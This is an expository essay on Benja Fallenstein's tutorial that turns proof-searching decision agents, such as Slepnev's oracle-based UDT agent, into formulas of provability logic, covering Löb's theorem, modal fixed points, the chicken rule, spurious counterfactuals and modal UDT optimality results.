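# Fallenstein's "From halting oracles to modal logic": turning proof-searching agents into formulas of provability logic

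## Before the post: agents that decide by searching for proofs

Benja Fallenstein's *From halting oracles to modal logic* is a short tutorial written for the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the safety of artificial intelligence. It shows how to take a program that chooses its action by checking which sentences of arithmetic have proofs, and rewrite it as formulas of modal logic. The formulas can then be solved mechanically to find out what the program does. Both the logic and this kind of program existed before the post.

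### Proofs about proofs

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms specify how zero, successor, addition and multiplication behave, and they allow proof by induction. PA's formulas are about numbers, but in 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that they can also describe formulas and proofs, by assigning every formula a numerical code. A proof is a finite list of formulas, so it has a code too. Because checking a proof is mechanical, "p codes a correct PA proof of the formula with code x" can be written as a very long statement about numbers. Putting "there is a p such that" in front of it gives a formula that is true of exactly the codes of provable sentences. PA can therefore prove things about what PA proves. "A is provable in PA" is usually written □A.

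Sentences can also refer to themselves. Gödel's diagonalization lemma gives, for any property C that arithmetic can express, a sentence B such that PA proves "B if and only if the code of B has property C". Programs can refer to themselves by quining. A program stores a template of its own text and uses it twice, once as instructions and once as material to quote, to obtain a complete copy of its source code. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 guarantees that this is always possible. Smorynski (1981), in *Fifty Years of Self-Reference in Arithmetic*, noted that logicians did not publish the arithmetical version in the same generality until 1962.

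Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability, and it is unprovable and hence true. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Martin Löb answered him three years later by proving a more general result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A. So PA proves "if A is provable, then A" only for those A that it proves anyway. This is surprising because everything PA proves is true, so one might expect PA to prove the implication for every A.

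The proof uses three facts: if PA proves A, it also proves □A; □(A → B) implies □A → □B; and □A implies □□A. Suppose PA proves □A → A.

1. By diagonalization there is a sentence B for which PA proves B ↔ (□B → A).
2. If B is provable, then □B → A is provable, and □B is provable too. Hence A is provable. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □B → □A.
3. Together with the supposition, this yields □B → A.
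4. But □B → A is equivalent to B. So PA proves B, therefore □B, and therefore A.

### Provability logic and its fixed points

Gödel-Löb provability logic (GL) describes provability without the details of arithmetic. It adds one operator, □, to propositional logic, along with the distribution axiom □(A → B) → (□A → □B) and the axiom □(□A → A) → □A, which is Löb's theorem written inside the logic. Its rules are modus ponens and the step from a theorem A to □A. Unlike many other modal logics, GL does not include the principle □A → A, because by Löb's theorem every formula would then be provable.

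A modal formula becomes a sentence of arithmetic when its variables are replaced with any sentences of arithmetic and each box is read as provability in PA. GL is sound for PA, meaning that whatever GL proves, PA proves under every such reading. The converse, completeness, is much harder to prove, and Robert Solovay did so in 1976. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that, together, these results show that a decidable logic captures everything PA can prove, in propositional terms, about its own provability, although no program can decide in general what PA proves. Deciding whether GL proves a formula takes memory that grows only polynomially in the formula's length. *A primer on provability logic*, a post from the same circle of researchers, recommends arguing informally about PA and carrying the conclusion over to GL instead of memorizing the axioms.

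The most important result for these agents is the fixed point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975. Boolos (1994), in *The fixed point theorem*, called it the most striking use of modal logic in the study of provability. If every occurrence of the variable p in a formula F(p) is inside a box, then there is a formula H without p such that GL proves H ↔ F(H). This H is the fixed point of F, and it is unique in the sense that GL proves any two fixed points equivalent. Without the box condition, a fixed point may not exist or may not be unique, since p ↔ ¬p has no solution and every sentence solves p ↔ p. A formula is called fully modalized if all its variables occur only inside boxes.

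The primer adds that the theorem also covers several equations in several unknowns at once, and that uniqueness extends beyond modal formulas. If PA proves that some sentence of arithmetic satisfies the equation, PA also proves that sentence equivalent to the modal solution. This holds however complicated the sentence is, so it applies to complicated statements such as "this program returns 1".

When F consists of a single box with p somewhere inside, replacing p with "true" (⊤) gives the fixed point. This is a special case of a recipe on the Arbital page *fixed point theorem provability logic*.

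- For p ↔ □p the recipe gives □⊤. PA certainly proves ⊤, so □⊤ is equivalent to ⊤. Any sentence equivalent to its own provability is thus provable, which answers Henkin.
- For p ↔ □¬p it gives □¬⊤, or □⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction. A sentence equivalent to the provability of its own negation is therefore equivalent to "PA is inconsistent". To check this, GL must prove □⊥ ↔ □¬□⊥. From left to right this holds because a contradiction implies everything. From right to left, ¬□⊥ is the same as □⊥ → ⊥, and the Löb axiom turns □(□⊥ → ⊥) into □⊥. The sentence is false, assuming PA is consistent, but PA cannot refute it.

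### Halting oracles and updateless decision theory

No ordinary program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A halting oracle is an imagined device that can. It can also determine whether a sentence has a proof in PA. A program can list all PA proofs one after another and stop when it reaches a proof of the sentence, so it stops if and only if a proof exists. Watching the program run would never show that no proof exists, but the oracle can determine whether the program will stop.

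When Slepnev published the agent described below, a reader pointed out that a halting oracle answers questions about ordinary programs, not about programs that call the oracle themselves, as the agent does. Slepnev replied that the agent only asks whether a proof search stops, and a proof search is an ordinary program. The sentence it searches for may well mention the agent. PA then needs some assumptions about the oracle, but weak ones seem to be enough, such as that the same question always gets the same answer.

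The decision theory is updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. It is meant for situations in which the world responds to what an agent's algorithm outputs, and not only to what the agent physically causes. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor offers an agent two boxes. One holds 1,000. The other holds 1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take that box alone, and nothing if it expects the agent to take both. The contents are fixed before the agent chooses, so taking both seems to gain an extra 1,000, yet agents who take one box end up with far more. According to the summary in *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014), an agent in Dai's formulation considers each policy it might follow, conditions on the statement that its algorithm follows that policy, and picks the policy with the highest expected utility.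 A prediction made by running or analysing the same algorithm then varies with the choice. This doesn't settle what it means to condition on such a statement when the algorithm is a fixed piece of code whose output is a mathematical fact.

### Slepnev's agent on Newcomb's problem

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gave an exact answer for a simple setting, building on an idea worked out with Vladimir Nesov. The whole world is a program U, the universe program, which computes a payoff. The agent is a subprogram A that U may call more than once. Both can consult the oracle, and A has the source code of both. For Newcomb's problem, with action 1 for taking the one box and action 2 for taking both, the universe amounts to this:

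```
def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    if A() == 1:
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

The first call to A is the prediction and the second is the choice. The agent then works as follows.

1. For each action a, check whether PA proves A() ≠ a. If it does for some a, return that a at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a payoff u such that PA proves "A() = a → U() = u". If some action has no such u, stop without an answer.
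3. Return the action whose u is highest.

Step 1 is called the chicken rule, from the phrase "playing chicken with the universe". It makes the agent do whatever PA has just proved it will not do. Two lemmas show the purpose of this seemingly perverse rule.

Lemma 1 is that PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000" and "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000". This follows from the text of U alone, because both calls to A return the same value.

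Lemma 2 is that PA proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose it proved "A() = 1 → U() = 42". Combined with Lemma 1, this would give a proof of A() ≠ 1. Step 1 would then make the agent return 1, so PA would have proved a falsehood. (If PA also proved A() ≠ 2 and the agent checked that first, it would return 2, with the same result.) This cannot happen if PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. So step 1 never returns an action, step 2 finds the payoffs 1,000,000 and 1,000, and step 3 returns 1, which means the agent takes one box and gets the million.

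A program that always returns 1 would do as well here, as one reader pointed out. But Slepnev's A is written without Newcomb's problem in mind, and it also chooses correctly in many other universes, including the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. It does not need to be given the locations of its copies in U, and it behaves just as well in any scrambled program that is provably equivalent to U.

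Slepnev at first wrote that a proof of a wrong payoff would make the theory inconsistent, and changed this to "unsound" after a reader objected. A theory can be unsound without being inconsistent. For example, PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" contains no contradiction, but it proves something false. The comments under the post discuss how much soundness the argument needs. For the action that the agent checks first, consistency is enough. Let p be "A returns this action". Step 1 guarantees □¬p → p, and PA can verify that from the code, so if PA proved ¬p, it would also prove p. The equation p ↔ □¬p is closely related, and inconsistency appears in both. If there are two actions, the argument for the other one needs the slightly stronger assumption that PA does not prove its own inconsistency.

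PA cannot prove that the agent takes one box. If it proved A() = 1, it would prove A() ≠ 2, and step 1 would make the agent return 2. Nor can it prove Lemma 2, because proving that any statement is unprovable in PA would also prove PA's consistency, which PA cannot do if it is consistent. Proving that the agent takes one box requires a stronger theory, such as standard set theory. Slepnev saw this gap as the merit of the design. The world is deterministic and the agent is part of it, but the agent's own proof system cannot prove what the agent will do, so "if I took the other action" keeps a sensible meaning. The agent is also exactly optimal relative to PA, in the sense that if PA proves a payoff for every action, the agent takes the action with the highest payoff.

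Slepnev acknowledged that it is easy to write a universe in which some action has no provable payoff, and that the agent stops at step 2 there. Slepnev expected the agent to succeed on roughly the "fair" or extensional problems, in which the outcome depends only on the action and not on how the agent chose it, but had no strong argument that it succeeds on exactly those. Games between players with different algorithms or payoffs remained an open problem.

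### The five-and-ten problem

The need for the chicken rule is clearest in an easy problem that any sensible procedure should solve. The agent gets 5 if it takes 5 and 10 if it takes 10, and nothing in the problem predicts its choice. An agent that looks for provable conditionals of the form "if I do this, I get that" should find the two obvious ones and take 10.

The trouble is that a conditional in logic is true whenever its first half is false. If the agent does not take 10, then "if it takes 10, it gets 0" is true, and so is "if it takes 10, Santa appears", to adapt Slepnev's example. If PA can prove that the agent does not take 10, it can also prove all of these conditionals. Slepnev called them "silly"; the later name is "spurious counterfactuals". They hold only because the agent provably does not take the action, so they give no information about what would happen if it did.

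Benson-Tilsen showed how they can lead an agent to choose the worse action. Suppose we remove step 1, keep the oracle, and have the agent try possible payoffs in a fixed order, recording for each action the first payoff that PA proves it has. Suppose also that it tries 5 first for taking 5, and 0 first for taking 10. PA proves "if A takes 5, the payoff is 5", so the agent records 5 for taking 5. It then checks whether PA proves "if A takes 10, the payoff is 0". Taking 10 actually pays 10, so PA can prove this conditional only if it proves that A does not take 10, which means that A takes 5. If PA proves the conditional, the agent records 0 for taking 10 and takes 5. If not, the agent moves on to the correct payoff, 10, and takes 10.

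Let p be the statement "A takes 5". A takes 5 exactly when PA proves that it does, and PA can prove this equivalence, p ↔ □p, from A's code. The fixed point is ⊤, so A takes 5 and PA proves that it does. Benson-Tilsen's own derivation uses Löb's theorem directly. If A provably takes 5, then the spurious conditional about 10 is provable, so A finds it and takes 5. This establishes □p → p, and p follows by Löb's theorem.

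No step of this involves a false statement. The conditional "if it takes 10, it gets 0" is true because the agent never takes 10, a choice it makes because of that same conditional.

The argument depends on the search order, because PA must be able to prove that the agent would find the spurious conditional before the correct one. If PA could prove this for every order, a parallel argument would prove that the agent takes 10, and PA would be inconsistent. This makes the failure hard to predict, since two agents that differ only in which payoffs they try first can behave differently in the same trivial universe.

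Restoring step 1, the chicken rule, blocks this derivation. If PA proves that A takes 5, it also proves that A does not take 10, so the rule makes the agent take 10. The assumption no longer implies that A takes 5, so the derivation lacks the □p → p that Löb's theorem requires. Since PA is sound, it cannot prove that the agent avoids either action, and the only conditionals the agent can find are those that follow from the payoffs the universe assigns.

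Earlier proposals tried to avoid spurious proofs in other ways. One capped the length of the proofs the agent would consider, but Slepnev objected that the cap is arbitrary because nothing in the universe program determines it. A reader suggested calling a conditional spurious when its first half has a refutation shorter than any proof of the conditional itself. Slepnev answered that someone could defeat this test by tweaking the formal system so that some proofs come out longer than others. Another reader wanted to drop step 1 and have the agent disregard, at the end, any action that PA rules out. The reply was that PA might then prove which action the agent takes, and the agent would take it without comparing outcomes. This would be fatalism, since the agent would be working out what it is going to do instead of what it should do. Nesov had formulated the chicken rule in the spring of 2011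 for agents without an oracle, and also noticed that with an oracle the rule gives a much cleaner result.

Still, few people find the rule attractive. Benson-Tilsen complained that the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge. It avoids bad reasoning about its choice by ensuring that it cannot prove in advance what it will choose. The rule also might not survive reflection, since an agent able to edit its own source code might delete the clause. And it is hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. For them, the counterpart of a spurious proof is an action with probability zero, on which the agent cannot condition, and the counterpart of the rule is to take any such action immediately. In the framework Benson-Tilsen had in mind, this may only raise the probability from zero to an infinitesimal. But the complaint is hard to act on, because Benson-Tilsen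 proved in the same paper that for one simple class of agents, only the rule or a search order that mimics it guarantees the best action.

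## The post: from an oracle program to a modal formula

In 2014 MIRI organized its research around a technical agenda on what it called agent foundations. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that even extensive testing would not justify relying on a machine that surpasses humans in general reasoning. People would also need a precise statement of the problem the machine is supposed to solve. They draw a comparison with computer chess, where a full search of possible games is far too slow to run, but without the idea of such a search it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical program. Soares and Fallenstein thought that decision theory still lacked an idea of this kind. A deterministic agent takes only one of its available actions, and no existing theory gave a satisfactory account of what would happen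 if the same algorithm returned something else. According to *Welcome, new contributors!*, researchers had been discussing such questions in a closed email group and on the group blog LessWrong, and MIRI built the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum as a dedicated place for these discussions. Fallenstein's opening post, *Welcome!*, credits Slepnev with the initial impetus for the forum. Anyone could read it, but at first only invited members could write there.

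Fallenstein already knew how to turn proof-searching programs into modal formulas from work on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, studies "modal agents", which can read each other's source code and act on what they can prove about each other. One of them, FairBot, cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Suppose two people write FairBot independently, and let A and B be the statements that the first and the second program cooperate. The code gives A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. If PA proves A ∧ B, it proves each half, so both programs cooperate. This gives □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), and by Löb's theorem PA proves A ∧ B. The argument uses only the two programs' formulas.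 Slepnev applied the same method to UDT in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, but specified the agent as a procedure and not as an explicit formula. Fallenstein needed some thought to work out the formula, and wrote the tutorial for others who might have the same trouble.

The date of Fallenstein's tutorial is unclear. A list of links under Slepnev's post dates it to 3 February 2015, but the same list includes a comment on the tutorial dated 5 November 2014, so it was more likely written in early November 2014 or slightly before. Fallenstein's primer of 15 November also calls Slepnev's proposal recent, as the tutorial does. Other dates from the forum are unreliable too. The Alignment Forum's copy of Slepnev's post, under the screen name cousin_it (2017), is dated 24 August 2017, although MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) had listed the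 post more than two years earlier.

### Two actions

*From halting oracles to modal logic* begins with a universe U that pays 10 if the agent returns a1 and 5 if it returns a2. The agent wants 10 and checks each action in turn:

```
def A():
    if provable("A() = a1 → U() = 10"):
        return a1
    if provable("A() = a2 → U() = 10"):
        return a2
    return a2
```

The last line is an arbitrary default. The second test also leads to a2, so only the first test affects the result. A returns a1 if PA proves that doing so yields 10, and a2 otherwise.

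The quoted sentences must be sentences of arithmetic, even though they are about programs that call an oracle. Fallenstein uses a relation Run(m, n), which holds exactly when the oracle program with code number m halts and returns n. No ordinary program can compute this relation, but the language of PA can define it, much as it defines the corresponding relation for ordinary programs. "A() = a1 → U() = 10" then abbreviates Run(A, a1) → Run(U, 10). The definition covers the oracle's answers, so in PA, "a proof exists" can replace "the oracle answers yes".

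Let a stand for "A returns a1" and u for "U returns 10". PA proves u ↔ a from U's code and a ↔ □(a → u) from A's code. Substituting a for u in the second formula gives a ↔ □(a → a). Since PA proves a → a, □(a → a) is equivalent to ⊤, and so is a. Therefore A returns a1 and U returns 10.

This treats a as a simple variable, but it is an enormous sentence about code numbers and computations. Fallenstein remarks that the modal formulas are only an analogy up to this point. The fixed point theorem turns the analogy into a proof, because □(a → a) is fully modalized and the theorem applies even to a sentence as complicated as this one. In this example the answer is clear without the theorem, but harder equations need it.

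Slepnev had tried the same formula, □(a → o), with four different choices of the desired outcome o. If o is ⊤ or a itself, then a comes out true. If o is ¬a, the equation becomes a ↔ □(a → ¬a), which simplifies to a ↔ □¬a and has the fixed point □⊥. So a is false and o is true, which means the agent gets what it wants by not doing a. The agent fails only when o is ⊥, which no action could make true. Slepnev called this relation "logical causality", because o depends on a even though one mathematical fact does not cause another in the usual sense. Abram Demski, a researcher who commented on the post, thought the name was too broad. It suggests that one could ask what would follow if π were 3, but Slepnev's construction only covers suppositions about an agent's own action.

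Fallenstein's general recipe has four steps.

1. Write a program that uses a halting oracle to check whether PA proves certain fairly simple sentences. The sentences may mention the program's own output.
2. Using the source code, show in PA that the statement "the program returns this action" is a fixed point of some fully modalized formula.
3. Find a formula φ without variables that GL proves to be a fixed point of the same formula.
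4. Conclude that PA proves the statement about the program equivalent to φ.

Most of the human work is in step 2. PA has to prove the equivalence, so a formula that only seems to describe the program well isn't enough.

### Many actions and outcomes

Suppose there are m actions and n outcomes, with the outcomes numbered from worst to best. The variable ai is true when the agent takes action i, and uj is true when outcome j occurs. Exactly one of a1, …, am and exactly one of u1, …, un is true. The agent consists of formulas F1, …, Fm, one per action, which may contain any of the variables but only inside boxes. The universe consists of formulas G1, …, Gn, one per outcome, which may contain only the action variables, inside or outside boxes.

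The difference arises because the universe U can run the agent A, but not the reverse. U can call A as a subroutine and use the result, which corresponds to an action variable outside any box. If A tried to run U, then U would run A, which would run U again, and neither would ever finish. A has U's source code, but it can only search for proofs about U, and each search corresponds to a box around the sentence in question.

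We can find what the agent does by replacing each outcome variable in the F's with the matching G. Each outcome variable in the F's is inside a box, so any unboxed action variable in a G ends up inside one too. The result is a fully modalized system of equations in a1, …, am, which the fixed point theorem solves. In a comment on Slepnev's post, Fallenstein proposed defining a decision theory as any set of fully modalized formulas F1, …, Fm and a decision problem as any set G1, …, Gn, with the solution of the combined equations determining the action. This puts UDT and the modal agents in the same framework, since one can read Slepnev's UDT as a modal agent by choosing suitable outcomes.

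Fallenstein's version of Slepnev's agent asks the oracle, for every pair of an action and an outcome, whether PA proves that if the agent takes that action, that outcome occurs. It lists all the pairs for which the answer is yes. If the list is empty, it takes a1. Otherwise it takes the action paired with the best outcome on the list, or the lowest-numbered such action if there are several.

Fallenstein can turn this procedure into formulas because the agent's choice depends only on the oracle's finitely many answers. Each possible set of answers corresponds to a conjunction that contains □(ai → uj) for every pair with the answer yes and ¬□(ai → uj) for every pair with the answer no. Given those answers, the procedure returns a particular action. F1 is the disjunction of all the conjunctions that lead to a1, F2 of all those that lead to a2, and so on.

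With two actions and two outcomes there are four questions and sixteen possible sets of answers. Eleven of them lead to a1 and five to a2. The eleven simplify to

F1 = □(a1 → u2) ∨ (¬□(a2 → u2) ∧ (□(a1 → u1) ∨ ¬□(a2 → u1))).

The agent takes a1 if a1 provably gives the better outcome. It also takes a1 if neither action provably gives the better outcome, unless a2 provably gives the worse one and a1 does not. With three actions and four outcomes, the long version of the formula has to cover 4,096 sets of answers. Fallenstein knew that more compact formulas exist, but the long version makes it obvious that the translation is always possible.

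Fallenstein was unsure whether the tutorial would help anybody. The few replies were friendly. Slepnev adopted some of Fallenstein's notation and added a paragraph to the original post to explain how the procedure corresponds to a formula.

### Five-and-ten in modal form

The five-and-ten problem is now a short calculation. Let a1 pay 5 and a2 pay 10, and let u1 and u2 be the outcomes of getting 5 and 10, so u1 ↔ a1 and u2 ↔ a2. Since the agent takes exactly one action, a2 is equivalent to ¬a1. The four sentences the agent asks about then simplify as follows.

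| Sentence | Equivalent to | When PA proves it |
|---|---|---|
| a1 → u1 (taking 5 gives 5) | ⊤ | always |
| a2 → u2 (taking 10 gives 10) | ⊤ | always |
| a1 → u2 (taking 5 gives 10) | ¬a1 | if □¬a1 |
| a2 → u1 (taking 10 gives 5) | a1 | if □a1 |

The pair of a2 with 10 is always on the list, and no outcome is better than 10. Ties go to the lower-numbered action, so the agent takes a1 exactly when the pair of a1 with 10 is also on the list. By the third row, that pair is on the list exactly when PA proves ¬a1. So a1 ↔ □¬a1, and the fixed point is □⊥. Since PA is consistent, □⊥ is false, and the agent takes a2 and gets 10.

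PA itself proves only that the agent takes 5 if and only if PA is inconsistent. The agent finds no proof of either of the false-looking conditionals in the last two rows, because PA would have to prove its own consistency for the third and its own inconsistency for the fourth.

If the payoffs are swapped, so that a1 yields 10 and a2 yields 5, the pair of a1 with 10 is always on the list. No other pair has a higher payoff, and ties go to a1. Hence a1 ↔ ⊤, and PA proves that the agent takes a1. PA therefore also proves that the agent does not take a2, and so proves "if the agent takes a2, it gets 10". This spurious counterfactual is on the agent's list when it chooses, but it is harmless because the agent takes a1 and gets 10 anyway.

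### Why the chicken rule disappears

Slepnev's post originally stated that spurious counterfactuals are unprovable for this agent and left the proof as an easy exercise. In the comments, Fallenstein used the swapped example to show that this was not quite true, and suggested the weaker statement that the agent either obtains the best possible outcome or finds no spurious counterfactuals. Slepnev agreed, and the post now states that spurious counterfactuals can never lead to a suboptimal outcome. It still leaves the proof as an exercise.

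The proof is short for problems in which each action has a fixed payoff that PA can prove. If the agent also finds a proof that some action leads to a different payoff, PA proves that the agent does not take that action, because the two payoffs are incompatible. PA therefore proves every conditional beginning "if the agent takes this action", including the one that ends with the best outcome. That outcome is then on the agent's list, and the agent takes an action paired with it. Since PA proves only truths, the outcome occurs. If the agent finds no spurious counterfactuals, its list contains only the correct payoffs, so it takes the action with the highest payoff.

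This also explains why the agent has no separate chicken rule. Slepnev's 2011 agent looked for a single payoff for each action, so without the rule a spurious proof of a low payoff could have made a good action look bad. The modal version looks for all provable payoffs. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, the provable payoffs for that action include the best one, so the agent has a reason to take it. Demski called this an implicit chicken rule. Fallenstein remembered hearing the idea from Will Sawin and thought Sawin had attributed it to Slepnev. Slepnev could no longer remember why the explicit rule had been necessary.

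If the list of outcomes includes one that no action can bring about, the implicit chicken rule works just like the explicit one. Take Newcomb's problem, with a1 for one box, a2 for both boxes, and 1,000, 1,000,000 and 1,001,000 as the outcomes. Both calls to A return the same value, so no action yields 1,001,000. PA can then prove "if the agent takes a1, it gets 1,001,000" only if it proves ¬a1. The agent therefore takes a1 if PA proves ¬a1. Otherwise, it takes a2 if PA proves ¬a2. If PA proves neither, the agent compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and takes a1.

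Since ¬a1 is the same as a2, the agent takes both boxes according to the equation a2 ↔ (¬□a2 ∧ □¬a2). The solution is φ = ¬□⊥ ∧ □□⊥, which means that PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. We can check this by substituting φ for a2. If PA proves φ, it proves its own consistency and must be inconsistent, so □φ is equivalent to □⊥. And ¬φ is equivalent to □□⊥ → □⊥, so by the Löb axiom □¬φ is equivalent to □□⊥. The right-hand side is thus equivalent to ¬□⊥ ∧ □□⊥, which is φ. Since PA is sound, it does not prove its own inconsistency, so φ is false and the agent takes one box. The 2011 agent needed the same assumption.

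Slepnev suggested that the fair problems are those in which every action provably implies at least one outcome, and noted that the method obviously works for these. That is close to a definition of success, and it doesn't identify which interesting problems qualify. The method also requires finitely many outcomes. Demski pointed out that an agent with a prior over all programs as possible universes would face infinitely many outcomes, so the modal shortcut would not apply. Such an agent would have to spend a limited time searching for proofs and act on the best it had found.

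### Can a program do the calculation?

Fallenstein ended the tutorial by saying that finding the fixed points and evaluating their truth are both decidable, "unless I'm making a mistake?" If they are both decidable, an ordinary program could work out what the agent does.

*A primer on provability logic* states that a program can compute the fixed points, and a proof in its comments shows how to do this for several equations by eliminating one variable at a time. Deciding whether GL proves a formula could still take very long, since the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. Fallenstein thought the formulas for these agents might be short enough that this wouldn't matter.

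GL's theorems don't always settle whether a formula is true. In the five-and-ten problem, for example, a1 is equivalent to □⊥, which GL neither proves nor refutes. But every formula of GL without variables is equivalent to a combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on, using only "and", "or" and "not". Because PA is sound, all of these building blocks are false. A program can therefore put the formula into this form, replace each block with "false" and compute the result. LaVictoire and colleagues make a related point about their modal agents, using the sequence of theories that starts with PA and adds at each step the axiom that the previous theory is consistent. For any two of their agents, some theory in the sequence settles what they do against each other.

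No program can carry out step 2 of the recipe for every universe, because it would have to work out what arbitrary code does. But once someone has written the agent and the universe as modal formulas, an ordinary program can compute the agent's output, even though no ordinary computer could run the agent itself. Fallenstein soon wrote such a program in Haskell.

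## What the modal form made provable, 2014 and 2015

If a decision theory F and a decision problem G are both sets of formulas, and GL proves that exactly one formula in each set is true, then we can prove theorems about all such theories and problems at once. Fallenstein and others used this to ask how well any decision theory could do, and how close modal UDT comes.

### Extensional and evil problems

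Any agent will do badly on a problem that punishes it for its source code, so a reasonable test should include only the extensional, or "fair", problems. To define these formally, let a and b stand for the complete lists of action variables of two agents. The problem G is provably extensional if GL proves

(a ↔ b) → (G(a) ↔ G(b)).

If the action variables in G occur only outside boxes, this is a tautology of ordinary propositional logic. It can fail if they occur inside boxes. Suppose a problem rewards the agent exactly when □a1 is true. One agent always takes a1, and another takes a1 if PA is consistent. Both take a1, but PA can prove this only about the first, so only the first gets the reward.

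The LessWrong user drnickbone had argued informally that every decision theory fails on some fair problem. Fallenstein turned the argument into a construction that works against any modal decision theory F with at least two actions and two outcomes.

1. Let a stand for the action of the agent facing the problem, and b for the action that F would take. The agent gets the best outcome if a differs from b, and the second-best outcome if a is the same as b.
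2. To find out what F would do, put b in both places and solve the resulting equations for b. The fixed point theorem gives a solution B without variables.
3. Put B in place of b and leave a as it is. This is the "evil" problem for F.

When F faces this problem, its action has to satisfy the same equations that B satisfies. These equations have only one solution, so F does what B describes and gets the second-best outcome. An agent that always takes some other action gets the best outcome. The problem is provably extensional because a occurs only outside boxes.

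For modal UDT with two actions and two outcomes, step 2 produces the equation b2 ↔ (¬□b2 ∧ □¬b2) from the previous section. Its solution, φ = ¬□⊥ ∧ □□⊥, is false. Modal UDT therefore takes a1 and gets the second-best outcome, while an agent that always takes a2 gets the best. Modal UDT misses the best outcome because PA can't prove that φ is false.

One reader thought an agent could get around drnickbone's argument by using random bits, since nobody could then predict its action. The reply was that a predictor could still work out the agent's probabilities and penalize those. Another objection is that such problems only reward thinking longer. They contain a calculation slightly too hard for the chosen theory, and the rival wins because it has time to finish it. On this view the rival isn't any wiser, and the theory would do just as well if it were given the rival's decision.

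### Adding a true axiom

Fallenstein's optimality theorem makes that objection precise. For every provably extensional problem, there is a true formula φ such that modal UDT does as well as any agent can if modal UDT searches for proofs in PA plus φ. Fallenstein, Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had earlier proved a version for agents that only consider proofs up to a certain length, during Easwaran's two-day visit to MIRI. The modal version needs no new operator, because PA plus φ proves ψ exactly when PA proves φ → ψ, which GL can write as □(φ → ψ).

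An extensional problem gives each action a fixed outcome, the one an agent gets if it always takes that action. PA may be unable to prove what these outcomes are, but there are only finitely many, so a single formula φ can state them all.

1. Let i be an action with the best outcome, j. If modal UDT takes i, it does the same as an agent that always takes i, so by extensionality it gets j. PA plus φ can prove this.
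2. Modal UDT goes through the outcomes from best to worst and acts on the first conditional it can prove. It therefore acts on "if I take i, I get j", or on an earlier conditional that promises at least as much.
3. PA plus φ proves only truths, so the agent gets whatever that conditional promises. No agent can get anything better than j, so it gets j.

In the example above, the true axiom ¬□□⊥ is enough. It means that PA does not prove its own inconsistency. The axiom refutes ¬□⊥ ∧ □□⊥, so the agent can now prove that a2 leads to the best outcome, and it takes a2. But the strengthened agent is still a modal decision theory and has its own evil problem, so no single axiom works for every problem.

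Paul Christiano suggested a stronger version, which *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves. On any provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival decision theory, provided its proof system can prove which action the rival takes and what outcome the rival gets. The reason is much the same. Modal UDT can prove that copying the rival's action would bring the same outcome, so it either copies the rival or finds something at least as good first.

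Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that nobody has to tailor the axiom to the problem or the rival. An axiom that denies a string of boxes before ⊥ also denies all shorter strings. Any formula without variables reduces to a combination of such strings, so an axiom that denies a long enough string settles it. PA+n denotes PA plus the axiom that denies n boxes before ⊥, so PA+1 is PA plus "PA is consistent". For each provably extensional problem, modal UDT is optimal with PA+n once n is large enough. Fallenstein also checked that the result holds for agents with an explicit chicken rule.

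*On notation for modal UDT* explains why a modal decision theory never receives the decision problem, which has an empty slot for an agent, but only the universe that results once the agent is in the slot. Given the problem itself, the theory could be optimal on extensional problems by working out what each constant agent would get and taking the best action. But this would avoid the question Fallenstein cared about, which is how an agent should decide when it is an ordinary part of the universe and nothing marks it as a replaceable component.

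### Why optimal agents must play chicken

The theorem shows that modal UDT can be optimal, but leaves open whether a very different agent could be too. Benson-Tilsen studied this question by assuming that the universe is transparent, meaning that if action a_i in fact yields payoff u_i, then PA proves "if the agent takes a_i, the payoff is u_i". This is a strong assumption, but it makes a negative result more convincing, because an agent ought to do well at least in transparent universes.

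The 2014 paper covered agents that search through payoffs in a known order. A later theorem by the same researcher covers any agent that learns about the universe only by asking whether PA proves sentences of the form "if I take this action, I get this payoff", and that always stops, whatever answers it might get. For each action in a transparent universe, either PA proves such a sentence only for the true payoff, or PA proves that the agent does not take the action and therefore proves such a sentence for every payoff.

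The theorem gives a way to calculate what such an agent does. We first suppose that every action looks excluded and work out which action the agent would take. We then replace that action's entry with its true payoff, leave the others excluded, and work out which action the agent would take now. We continue until the agent chooses an action for the second time. Repeated use of Löb's theorem shows that the agent really takes this action.

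Suppose an agent in the five-and-ten problem lacks the chicken rule, and takes 5 when both actions look excluded and also when 5 has its true payoff and 10 looks excluded. The calculation stops there and the agent takes 5, without ever using the true payoff for 10, so it would still take 5 if 10 paid a million. To avoid this in every simple universe, an agent has to follow the chicken rule, which means taking each excluded-looking action in turn before it settles on the highest payoff. The agent may choose the order, but based only on the payoffs of actions it has already dealt with.

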